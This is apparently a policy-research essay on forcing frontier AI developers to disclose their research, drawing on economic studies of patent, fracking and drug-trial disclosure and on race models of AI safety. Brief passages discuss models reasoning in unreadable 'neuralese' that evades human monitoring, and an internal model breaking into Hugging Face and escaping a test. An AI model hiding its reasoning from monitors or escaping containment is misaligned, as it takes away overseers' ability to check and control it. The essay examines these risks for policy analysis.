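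| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and what researchers remember | Yes | Depends on the redactions |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs | Yes | Large for algorithms, smaller for data and computing power |

Cotra would welcome total research transparency but thinks it would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch.

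### Why sharing might remove the reason to race

According to the AI Futures Project, AI companies' main protection against competitors is their better algorithms, so they have a huge incentive to race for more of them. If everyone gets each algorithm at once, both the protection and the incentive disappear. In the earlier decision rule, *a* falls sharply for any project whose value lies in a new algorithm.

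The project's example concerns models whose reasoning humans can't read. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can check that text for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers instead, known as "neuralese", might be more capable but much harder to monitor. Many AI researchers would be sorry to lose the readable text, but each company has a reason to study neuralese because a competitor might develop it first.

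With total research transparency, a company would have little reason to develop neuralese, because it would make its model harder to monitor for an advantage that all its competitors would immediately share. It could also see from its competitors' experiments that none of them was making a serious attempt, so it wouldn't need its own programme as insurance.

Only the first of these two benefits requires companies to share their methods. A company that only wants insurance needs to know whether its rivals have a neuralese programme, not how the programme works. A much narrower disclosure rule could be enough for that, if it let companies verify that their rivals had no such programme.

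There is some evidence that companies can hold back from neuralese without either. Cotra reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR they did not use such architectures. But they were describing their own models, and a company could truthfully give that answer while researching neuralese for later use.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think government audits would have the same effect. An auditor may learn about a company's neuralese programme, but competitors don't, so the company still expects an exclusive advantage if the programme succeeds. Once it has invested, it also has a reason to persuade officials that neuralese is less dangerous than it sounds. Officials might struggle to find an independent opinion, because most of the experts with the latest information would work for the company.

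This argument is convincing for audits that only inform the government, but an auditor who can stop a project changes the incentive. In the earlier example, the secret project was worth 30 to the company before its cost of 20. If the company must spend the 20 before it learns whether the auditor will approve, the project stops being worthwhile once the chance of a veto exceeds one in three, since two-thirds of 30 is 20. Audits could therefore deter the work without sharing, but only if the auditors recognise the danger and are willing to act on it. Sharing would reduce the reward even if nobody in government understood the project.

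Rivals could also help with enforcement. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to call out violations. The AI Futures Project agrees that companies would gladly report a reckless competitor, but warns that all of them would be biased against rules for the whole industry, which is one reason it wants the public to see the research too.

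The project recommends total research transparency mainly to improve decisions by governments and companies, and secondarily to prevent either from abusing its power. Reducing the incentive to race is a less important reason, so transparency could be worth having even if the argument about racing turned out to be weak.

### What a developer would still own

Companies compete on more than algorithms. The AI Futures Project's proposal would leave computing power in private hands and much of the training data secret. The group's rough guess is that about a third of algorithmic progress, counting improvements to large datasets, would also stay private. Companies would also keep their customers, their brands and their staff's unwritten knowledge.

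A shared algorithm is worth more to companies with more computing power. If a new method makes every chip 20% more productive, a company that owns half the industry's chips receives half the total benefit, even though everyone has the method. That may easily justify the cost of the research if the company wants to sell more AI services, but not if it only wants to beat its competitors, because they have all improved by the same 20%.

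Sharing would therefore weaken the race for position more than the search for profit. The proposal for internal model transparency includes a similar concession, that better coding models bring in a great deal of revenue, as Anthropic's growth shows. Companies would still want to build these models even if they lost exclusive use of them for research.

Competition would probably also shift to whatever remains private. Companies that can't get ahead with better algorithms may buy more chips and train larger models, and the shared algorithms would make each chip more useful. This could be a problem for a country that adopted only disclosure. Under Plan A, the two governments would also control training runs, so a company couldn't get ahead just by buying more chips.

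A shift towards secret data would create dangers too, because training data and the tasks models practise on affect how the models behave. A company could cut corners on either without its rivals seeing exactly what it had done. Under total research transparency, outsiders could still test the resulting model, which is some protection.

The value of exclusivity also depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models lag closed ones by four months, which suggests that many advantages already disappear fairly quickly and that disclosure may take away only a few months of extra profit. Those months might be worth much more to a company whose AI does most of its research, because it could use them to build several better models. The argument for sharing is strongest in that case, but the leader would also have the most reason to resist it.

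AI's history is only weak evidence about whether mandatory disclosure would discourage racing. Google published less after OpenAI built a competing business on the transformer, which Google had published. A mandate would prohibit publishing less, so a company in Google's position might do less research instead. It might also do just as much, because it needs the results for its own products. Open publication didn't prevent the race that followed, but companies were free to stop publishing once they had more to lose, and a total transparency mandate would forbid that.

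### Helping laggards back into the race

Companies that are behind would get the leader's methods or models without paying for the failed experiments. Internal model transparency would probably speed up total AI progress in the short term, its author concedes, because lagging companies could return to the race. It could also make a slowdown harder to arrange, since more companies would have to agree.

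A disclosure rule might speed up progress at first and slow it later. When the rule takes effect, each company gets everything its rivals have already discovered, including techniques that work well together. After that, each has less reason to pay for new discoveries. Suppose, using invented figures, that the initial exchange moves the frontier forward by three months and research then runs 25 percent slower than it would have. The slower pace would cancel the initial gain after a year. A rule that starts shortly before a dangerous capability becomes possible could therefore bring it closer, while the same rule several years earlier might delay it.

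Having more companies near the frontier can also increase risk, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine why. Part of the reason is that each company adds another chance of an accident. If each company's project has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 5% with one company, 14% with three and 23% with five.

Each company may also have less reason to be careful. If each project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin every developer, a company working alone can remove that risk by stopping. If four others are going ahead, stopping only reduces the total risk from 67% to 59%. The company would give up the same profit for less than half the reduction in risk, so it is more likely to continue.

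More competitors also means less profit for each, which can discourage companies from taking part. With the lower cost of 10 in the earlier example, a project pays only if the company expects to keep more than 40% of its value. Five equal companies can't all keep that much, so some or all of them would stay out. The number of companies that could enter therefore matters less than the number that would still find it worthwhile. Easy copying is worrying when there is a large market left to share, because many companies can afford to take part and each still has something to gain.

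The AI Futures Project welcomes the return of laggards for another reason. It fears that a single company or country with the best AI could gain extreme power, and having many companies at a similar level makes that less likely. *Internal model transparency* makes the same point. Someone worried mostly about concentrated power might reasonably accept a higher risk of accidents in return, but someone worried mostly about accidents probably wouldn't, unless a separate agreement limited what all those companies could do.

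### A smaller lead leaves less time for caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related objection in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and thought openness about safety measures and developers' goals was probably good in the long term too. He was more worried about openness about source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities, because it could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives.

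A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but one that is only a week ahead could lose the race after even a short delay. Openness might then leave no developer able to win while using a safety method that takes time or makes the model less capable.

The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, largely because it assumes that sharing continues to the end, so finishing first brings little that others don't also get. In Bostrom's scenario, openness shrinks the leader's margin, but winning is still worth a great deal. Each conclusion can be right for the scenario it describes.

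The earlier decision rule shows where the balance lies. Extra testing is worthwhile for a company when

a·V·(fall in the chance of success) < L·(fall in the chance of an accident)

In the earlier example, testing reduced the company's expected accident losses by 5. The delay lost it 6.4 under secrecy but only 4 once disclosure had reduced a to 0.5, so it tested only under disclosure.

Suppose disclosure also brings rivals closer, so that the same delay lowers the chance of success by 0.15 instead of 0.08. With a still at 0.5, testing costs 7.5 and the company skips it again. It would test only if a fell below about 0.33. In this example, disclosure makes the company more careful if it reduces the prize by a larger factor than it increases the chance of success lost to delay.

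Partial openness could therefore be worse than either secrecy or full disclosure. If a developer has to reveal most of its methods but can keep the last few steps secret, its competitors catch up while the final advantage is still worth winning. Delayed publication could have a similar effect, because it brings developers to roughly the same level but still gives whoever makes the next discovery a few months of exclusive use. The argument for full disclosure doesn't support partial disclosure, which is much more likely to become law.

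Internal model transparency would give rivals the leader's model as soon as its own staff got it. This would narrow the gap between them, but each company could still combine the model with its private data and algorithms to build the next one. Whether companies would then race less depends on how much of their advantage comes from the model itself. That share is probably rising as AI does more of the research, but companies reveal too little about their internal work for outsiders to measure it.

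### Would companies also spend less on safety?

Mandatory disclosure is supposed to slow automated AI research by making companies less willing to invest in discoveries they can't keep to themselves, but it may slow safety research for the same reason. A developer could wait for a competitor to work out how to control a dangerous model and then use the method for free.

Opening research to rivals would probably slow safety research less than capabilities research. Because customers underpay for safety, a company seldom earns much from having better safety methods than its rivals. It benefits mostly by preventing accidents with its own models, and it keeps that benefit even if a competitor copies the methods. The same applies to testing a particular model, which nobody else may be willing to pay for. The exception is work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as teaching it to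 follow instructions reliably. A company can sell that improvement, so it would earn less if rivals could use the same research.

Lower profits could also make companies less careful. L includes the future business that a serious accident may destroy, so L falls if disclosure makes that business less valuable. In the example, a company with a = 0.5 and the original delay chooses to test when L is 200, but not if lower future profits reduce L to below 160. Safety teams also need money, and a company with low profits may cut work that brings in no revenue.

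Outsiders might make up for some of this. The AI Futures Project points out that only a small fraction of the people who could do alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) can use the latest models and see the latest evidence. Total research transparency would let the rest buy computing time and run their own experiments. Internal model transparency would also give rival companies' safety teams access, and its author suggests adding trusted evaluators such as METR. The author thinks those safety teams could have found problems in the internal OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, though a rival with early access to a powerful model may assign most of its staff to using it.

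The AI Futures Project also admits that full publicity could discourage some safety work inside companies. A company that tests how its model misbehaves would be unable to hide embarrassing results, so it might choose research that looks good instead, which the project calls "safety theater". Outside researchers could still run the embarrassing tests if someone paid for the computing time, which can be expensive on the largest models. A public fund for this would be a useful addition to any of these designs, since companies that lose part of their profits to disclosure are unlikely to pay for it.

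## What patents, drug trials and company accounts show about forced disclosure and research investment

Governments have forced companies in several industries to reveal information they would rather have kept from competitors, and economists have measured how much research those companies did afterwards. In the earlier decision rule, disclosure lowers both the share of an innovation's value that the disclosing company keeps (a) and the cost of similar work for anyone who learns from the disclosure (c). A study that tracks only an industry's total spending can miss both effects, because one may cancel the other.

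### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The US patent office used to publish that description only when it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing, starting with applications filed on 29 November 2000. At least 25 Nobel laureates had opposed the idea in a letter to the Senate because they thought it would harm small inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

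Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 for inventions that also had a European application. The European applications served as a comparison group because the European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since 1977. After US law changed, the US applications received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their European counterparts. They also took 25% to 29% less time to collect their first few citations.

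All these inventions were already public in Europe, so the increase probably came from making them easier to find. The effect was larger for inventions whose foreign version was in Japanese. The amount of detail matters too. *A Review of the Accounting Literature on Innovation* (Glaeser and Lang, 2023) reports Dyer and colleagues' finding that patents led to fewer follow-on inventions when the examiner required less detail about the invention. If a law only requires AI developers to publish vague summaries of their methods, rivals may learn very little from them.

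The twins can't show whether companies did more research, because the same company usually owns both. To find out, Hegde and colleagues compared US-listed companies by how slowly the patent office had granted patents in their fields, since companies in slow fields had the most secrecy to lose. When one company's disclosures sped up by about 16 months more than another's, its research spending rose by about 4% relative to the other's. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the savings from learning outweighed the losses from free-riding.

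### A fall in research under the same law

Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, studied the same law and found the opposite. The study covered companies that patented regularly, from five years before the change to five years after. It compared those that had typically kept their applications unpublished for more than 18 months with the rest. The first group cut its R&D intensity, a measure of research spending relative to company size, by 10% to 13% of its earlier level.

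The dot-com crash is the main alternative explanation for both results. Patents on transmitting digital information had taken about 48 months to be granted, compared with 19 for artificial flowers and wigs, which meant that many of the companies most exposed to the law were in fields that the crash hit hard. The crash would explain a fall in research more easily than a rise. But Valentine got similar results after leaving out high-technology companies, and the affected companies did not cut their spending on rent, as they might have if they were cutting costs generally. Hegde and colleagues found that research spending at the most and least exposed companies had moved similarly before the law.

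Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured exposure. Hegde and colleagues used the average delays in a company's fields, which its competitors would largely share. Their 4% therefore combines what companies lost by revealing their own work with what they gained by seeing everyone else's. Valentine used each company's own delays, which should capture more of the loss. Company size probably matters too, because the largest quarter of companies in Valentine's sample did not change their R&D intensity, while smaller ones reduced theirs.

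Kim and Valentine's *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (2021) found that innovation increased at companies whose rivals had to reveal more and decreased at companies that had to reveal more themselves. Under a disclosure mandate, every frontier developer would belong to both groups. The developer with the most unpublished discoveries would lose the most by disclosing and learn the least from its rivals, which supports the earlier prediction that disclosure discourages leaders and encourages followers.

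The Act gave companies two ways to limit their losses from disclosure. They could keep an application secret until the patent was granted if they gave up foreign protection. Applicants did this for 8.6% of applications on average, and for as many as 25% in fields such as electric circuits. Inventors could also claim royalties from anyone who used the published invention before the grant. Total research transparency would offer neither protection, so leading AI developers would probably lose more under it than leading companies did under the Act.

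Glaeser and Lang report that companies tend to delay patent publication when they compete over new ideas and speed it up when they compete for customers, because revealing a strong invention can deter rivals. AI developers follow a similar pattern when they publish impressive test scores but withhold their methods.

### When accounts reveal a profitable market

Disclosure can discourage research even if it contains no technical detail. EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements and a report on their risks, strategy and research activity, but countries can exempt smaller private companies from most of these requirements. The size limits differ between countries and affect industries differently. For example, a limit based on the number of employees means that more companies must report in labour-intensive industries.

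*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used these differences to compare industries in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. It applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of company sizes, because a technology boom that pushed one country's companies past the limits could otherwise have made reporting seem to increase innovation.

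When the rules covered an extra 10 percentage points of an industry's companies, the share of companies that introduced something new fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 38%. The average company's innovation spending fell by 16%. Total spending in the industry did not fall significantly, because a few companies, mostly larger ones, spent more.

An invented example shows how both can be true. If nine small companies each cut their spending from 1 to 0.8 and one large company raises its spending from 100 to 101.8, the average percentage change is a fall of about 18%, but total spending stays at 109.

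The likely reason is that large competitors can learn from accounts which small markets are profitable. Evidence from Germany, which did not enforce its reporting rule until a reform in 2007, is consistent with this. The reform applied only to companies with limited liability, so Breuer and colleagues compared local markets where most companies had it with markets where few did, using data on more than 20,000 companies from 2002 to 2013. Total innovation spending fell in the more affected markets, mostly in those with only one or two companies, where hardly any others nearby could benefit from the information.

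Unmeasured differences between countries' industries could still explain part of the European result, and the surveys don't record how valuable each innovation was. The shift towards large companies may also come from the rule's design. The largest companies had to report everywhere, so the comparison shows what happened when smaller ones had to report too.

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on the largest AI developers, so smaller developers can read the larger ones' reports without having to publish as much themselves. If those reports contained valuable information, research might spread to more companies instead of concentrating in a few.

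### Copying fracking recipes

Gas companies fracture shale by pumping in water, sand and chemicals, and the mixture affects how much gas a well produces. When an environmental law required them to disclose the chemicals, they objected that this would expose trade secrets. In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) could test the objection because they had complete records of the chemicals companies used before and after disclosure. They tracked when information about thousands of wells became available and whether other companies changed their choices in response.

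Fracking companies' mixtures became more alike in a way that suggested copying. The companies that chose carefully whom to copy got more productive wells. But Fetter and colleagues report that the most productive companies, whose innovations others copied most often, innovated less. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019) describes competitors catching up while the leaders experiment less. Companies might also have converged by learning the same lessons from their own wells, but the timing of the disclosures makes that less likely to explain the whole change.

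The gas drilling case is the closest match to method disclosure in AI, because companies had to reveal how they got their results and received no exclusive rights in return. But a gas company keeps its drilling land and can usually sell its gas even if a neighbour's wells improve. AI developers compete for the same customers, so copying could cost a leading developer more than it cost a leading gas company.

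Companies may also delay exploring because they want another company to go first. In *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment*, Covert and Sweeney model two companies that each decide when to explore. Less disclosure reduces free-riding, but it also prevents the companies from combining what they know.

Suppose two companies own neighbouring plots, and there is a 30% chance that both plots contain gas and a 70% chance that neither does. A well costs 10, and the gas in each plot is worth 40. A company that drills immediately has an expected profit of 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2. If its neighbour drills first and publishes the result, the company can drill only if the neighbour finds gas, which raises its expected profit to 0.3 × (40 − 10) = 9. Both companies would therefore prefer to wait for the other to drill. If results stay secret, waiting is worth much less, so both may drill, and if there is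 no gas they waste 20 between them instead of 10.

An AI developer could similarly wait to see whether a rival's expensive and risky training run works. But in the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the developer loses less than 7 from the delay, the difference between 9 and 2. In a close race, it could easily lose more. Disclosure is therefore more likely to slow down early exploratory research than a final push towards a valuable capability.

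### Learning from other companies' drug trials

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies and institutions that run drug trials to publish detailed results. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that drug developers suspended significantly more of their ongoing projects after the Act and started fewer new ones. Their comparison relies on differences in how much information was available before the law. They attribute the change mainly to companies learning from competitors' failures, and found a stronger effect where money was scarce.

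The financial crisis could also explain the result, since it began around the same time and made funding harder to get. The comparison rules this out only if the crisis affected the groups equally. The savings may also benefit the public, because a company that abandons a hopeless drug exposes fewer patients to it.

Later evidence makes the effect on total research less clear. In 2017 a new rule extended the disclosure duty to more trials, including trials of drugs that regulators had not approved. Trials then took longer to complete and companies left longer gaps between the early phases, which is consistent with companies waiting for competitors' results. But companies also started more trials, mostly of existing drugs, so they may have been following others' successes as well as avoiding their failures.

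*Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* reports that after the 2007 Act, affected companies had more recalls and more complaints to the regulator about side effects and faulty products. Outsiders may have noticed more problems once they could read the results, but an increase in actual problems would produce the same figures.

Many sponsors didn't comply, despite the threat of fines. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* describes a deadline of one year after a trial ends and penalties of up to $10,000 a day, or up to $3.65 million for a year's delay, which is more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Drug companies were less likely to disclose than public institutions, and disclosure was especially poor for drugs in competitive markets.

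Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) reports on a study with a partly different result. Competition made companies comply faster, but they also changed the stated objectives of their trials more extensively. A prompt report may therefore be less informative than it looks. The 2007 Act was partly ignored, so full compliance could have had larger effects than studies of the Act measured.

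### Changing what companies research

Companies can respond to disclosure rules by changing what they research but not how much they spend. The clearest evidence of a lasting change comes from a policy that forced companies to keep inventions secret. During the Second World War, the US patent office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. Each order withheld the patent, banned disclosure and temporarily stopped the inventor from selling the invention. The office lifted the orders all at once when the war ended.

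*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that companies subject to these orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. The shift was clearest at companies that had received orders at high rates. Some companies, particularly those outside the wartime research effort, stopped patenting altogether for a time. Gross also found that later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time.

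The main difficulty is that patents are an incomplete record of research, since a company could have kept working in the same field without applying for them. The end of the war also changed the demand for military technology. The orders prohibited disclosure, but like a disclosure mandate, they reduced what an inventor could earn from exclusive use. If AI developers lost most of the reward for new algorithms, a shift towards private data could likewise last for years.

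The patent law also changed the direction of research. Hegde and colleagues measured how much later patents overlapped with earlier ones. Overlap rose by about 12% at the median, which suggests that inventors borrowed more from loosely related work. Overlap fell by 2.1% among the most similar patents, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, so companies were probably duplicating each other's work less often.

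Less duplication could be valuable in AI, because fewer companies would repeat the same dangerous experiment. But a company that sees a competitor's patent application has a special reason to avoid the same idea, because it probably can't own it. An AI developer that saw a competitor's successful method under total research transparency would be free to use it.

Forced disclosure seems to have reduced original work more than copying in at least two of the cases. In Europe, reporting rules reduced innovations that companies had developed themselves but not imitations, and in fracking the leaders innovated less while others copied them. A similar effect could make AI safer if the greatest danger comes from untried methods such as neuralese, but more dangerous if the main problem is the number of companies with a known capability, such as breaking into computer networks.

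### Applying the results to frontier AI

The AI proposals would leave companies with less protection than most of these rules did.

| What companies had to reveal | What they could still keep | Effect on companies that revealed it | Effect on companies that could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Exclusive rights, if they got the patent | Less innovation | More innovation |
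| Company accounts | Patents and technical secrets | Less innovation, especially at small companies | More innovation, especially at large companies |
| Fracking chemicals | Drilling land | Less innovation by the most productive companies | Better wells for careful copiers |
| Drug trial results | Patents on the drugs | More complaints and recalls | More suspended projects |

Patents are the most misleading comparison. The 1999 Act removed about two years of secrecy and left inventors' exclusive rights in place, whereas total research transparency would remove nearly all secrecy about algorithms and grant no exclusive rights. The 4% rise in research after the Act is therefore a poor guide even to whether AI research would rise or fall under total transparency. The fracking study is a better guide to what might happen to the leading AI developers, but the companies in it were adjusting a chemical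 mixture, and frontier AI research costs far more and could bring a much larger reward.

AI also moves too fast for disclosure after 18 months to matter much. Competitors already seem to catch up within months, so most methods would be out of date by the time a patent-style rule made them public. Immediate disclosure could have a much larger effect. Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose most in fields where technology changed quickly, but this may not hold for frontier AI, where change is extremely fast and the leaders may have more to lose.

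The studies also average over hundreds or thousands of companies, where a change at one rarely affects the industry, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If disclosure led the leading developer to slow down and two followers to speed up, the average effect would look like an increase in research, but the most advanced models might still arrive later.

None of the studies measured research that endangers outsiders. Research spending is a poor measure of that danger, because the same budget can pay for a dangerous project and for the tests that make it safer. If an AI developer cut its safety testing, a study of research budgets would count that as a fall in research. Drug trials come closest to research of that kind, since they can injure patients, but drug companies already face oversight before a trial begins.

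## How knowing who is ahead changes the willingness to take risks

A developer may change its plans once it learns how far ahead or behind it is, even if the disclosure gives it no method to copy. In several models of technology races, whether this knowledge makes developers more or less careful depends mainly on how much a small lead is worth.

### A race in which the best performer always wins

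*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

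A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The laggard would then win with an AI that works with a probability of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the laggard gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore tempting when

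s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the laggard to cut safety and win, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The laggard could win by setting its safety just under 0.3, but that is worth slightly less to it than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win. If the two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

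When μ and e are both 1, the lead averages one-third. The leader's safety therefore also averages one-third, and the expected risk of disaster is two-thirds.

The risk is lower if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both then choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s to the team, so it gains εs. It also loses ε/2, because the extra danger matters only in the half of cases where it would have won without the cut. The gain equals the loss at s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. Both results match the paper's general formulas.

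Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes the race more dangerous, but in this example all of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety s = x/2. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3, and the risk is already 2/3 before any team learns about a rival.

This matters for disclosure because frontier developers already know a good deal about their own models, and a disclosure law would add knowledge of their rivals. The paper suggests that AI developers in 2013 were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is less plausible now that companies test their models constantly. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

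| μ | e | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Learning rivals' capabilities doesn't change the risk in the first row, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third. In the second row, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a risk-taking team wins only if its rival is also weak. With full information, even a very capable leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. As μ grows, the teams become much less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability.

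In the third row, losing matters less to the teams, so a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. A leader that can't see its lead doesn't know that the lead is large enough for this.

More competitors make a public race riskier. With five teams instead of two, the full-information risk in the first row rises from 67% to 83%, because the second-best team is usually closer to the best.

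The formula s = Δ/e also bears on the earlier question of whether opening research to rivals makes the leader more careful. Method disclosure shrinks the lead (Δ), but it may also reduce enmity (e), because a loser that can use the winner's discoveries loses less. If disclosure halves both, the leader's safety (s) stays the same. Capability disclosure gives losers nothing to use, so it does not change enmity.

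### When a small lead decides less

The best performer doesn't always win a real research race, because luck matters too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, keep the rest of Armstrong's model but make the outcome a matter of probability. If two teams' performances are k₁ and k₂, then

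chance that team 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit it becomes Armstrong's race. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

Consider two equally capable teams that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. The cut costs it ε/2, as before. The two balance at

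s = 2/(m·e)

With e = 1, both teams take full precautions if m is 2 or less. Their safety falls to 0.67 at m = 3 and to 0.1 at m = 20. Armstrong's race is the extreme case, in which equal teams take no precautions.

Now suppose m = 3 and one team's capability is 1 higher than the other's. The leader takes full precautions. The laggard cuts its safety to 0.43 but wins only 22% of the time. The risk of disaster is about 13%, compared with 33% when the teams are equal. Revealing capabilities therefore makes the race safer if the teams turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they are close.

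Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the balance between these effects depends on decisiveness (m). In their simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the race is more dangerous with private capabilities when m is below about 6, and with public capabilities when m is above that. They also prove that teams are always at least as safe when they know no team's capability as when they know only their own.

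As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly become careful, because cutting corners no longer gives them much of an advantage. Teams that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. The weak ones continue to cut corners, and they sometimes win when luck matters.

In the example with a gap of 1, all the improvement comes from the leader. The laggard is less careful than it would be against an equal, since it can win only by gambling. This matters in AI because the loser can also cause a disaster. An internal model may escape from a test whether or not its developer is ahead, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

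Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to the case where the outcome also depends on the rival's precautions, and find that this makes the race more dangerous. Each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In Armstrong's example with teams that know nothing, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. Risk also rises in the simulations with public information.

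### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War weapons programmes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. According to the article, credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

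The Soviet Union, a close rival of the United States, publicly demonstrated that it could orbit a satellite when it launched Sputnik in 1957. The US satellite programme had suffered repeated delays, but it put its first satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

One case for each situation is weak evidence, especially when the cases were chosen to illustrate the article's model. The main danger of the missile race was also war, rather than an accident in development. But the missile case does show that an unverified claim can speed up a race. AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress, such as attracting investors and staff, and a rival that believes them may rush unnecessarily. A disclosure law that made companies prove their claims could reduce the risk in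 such cases.

Decisiveness can rise during a race, as it did in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily to build one faster, and later went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

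Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities helps early in a race but that private knowledge is safer in its final stages. It isn't obvious which stage frontier AI has reached. Competitors have usually caught up within months, which suggests that a small lead has decided little so far, but automated AI research could change that. Companies that expect this change will act as if a small lead were decisive, even if they are wrong. Governments may therefore demand capability disclosure most urgently when it has become dangerous.

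In a summary of their article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too much on any single model, including theirs. They also note that leading AI companies had published their capabilities for years while investing in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict. Both models are also limited because each team makes only one choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that in Armstrong's race, this leaves no room for rivals to observe each other and coordinate, for instance by slowing down together.

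### When news discourages a rival and when it spurs one

Companies in a longer race can adjust as news arrives. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent and continuously decide how hard to work. When a firm knows that its rival has made its first breakthrough, it works less if it hasn't made its own and harder if it has.

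A numerical example of Kocourek's model shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the patent is worth 1, research costs a firm half the square of its effort, and the firms don't discount future profits.

| Breakthroughs so far | Effort of the first firm | Effort of the second firm | Combined effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| One by the first firm | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
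| One by each firm | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The first breakthrough reduces the laggard's effort by about 30%. If the laggard then catches up, combined effort more than doubles. News that two developers are tied near the end of a race could therefore speed them up much more than news of a gap slows them down.

A lagging developer's reaction depends on whether it thinks it can still catch up. According to Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, news of a rival's progress makes it more valuable for an AI laboratory to speed up if the market is still open to competition, and less valuable if the rival's lead is insurmountable. Frontier developers are close enough together that most probably believe they can catch up, so they seem more likely to speed up than to give up. A small company that can't afford the computing power might react differently.

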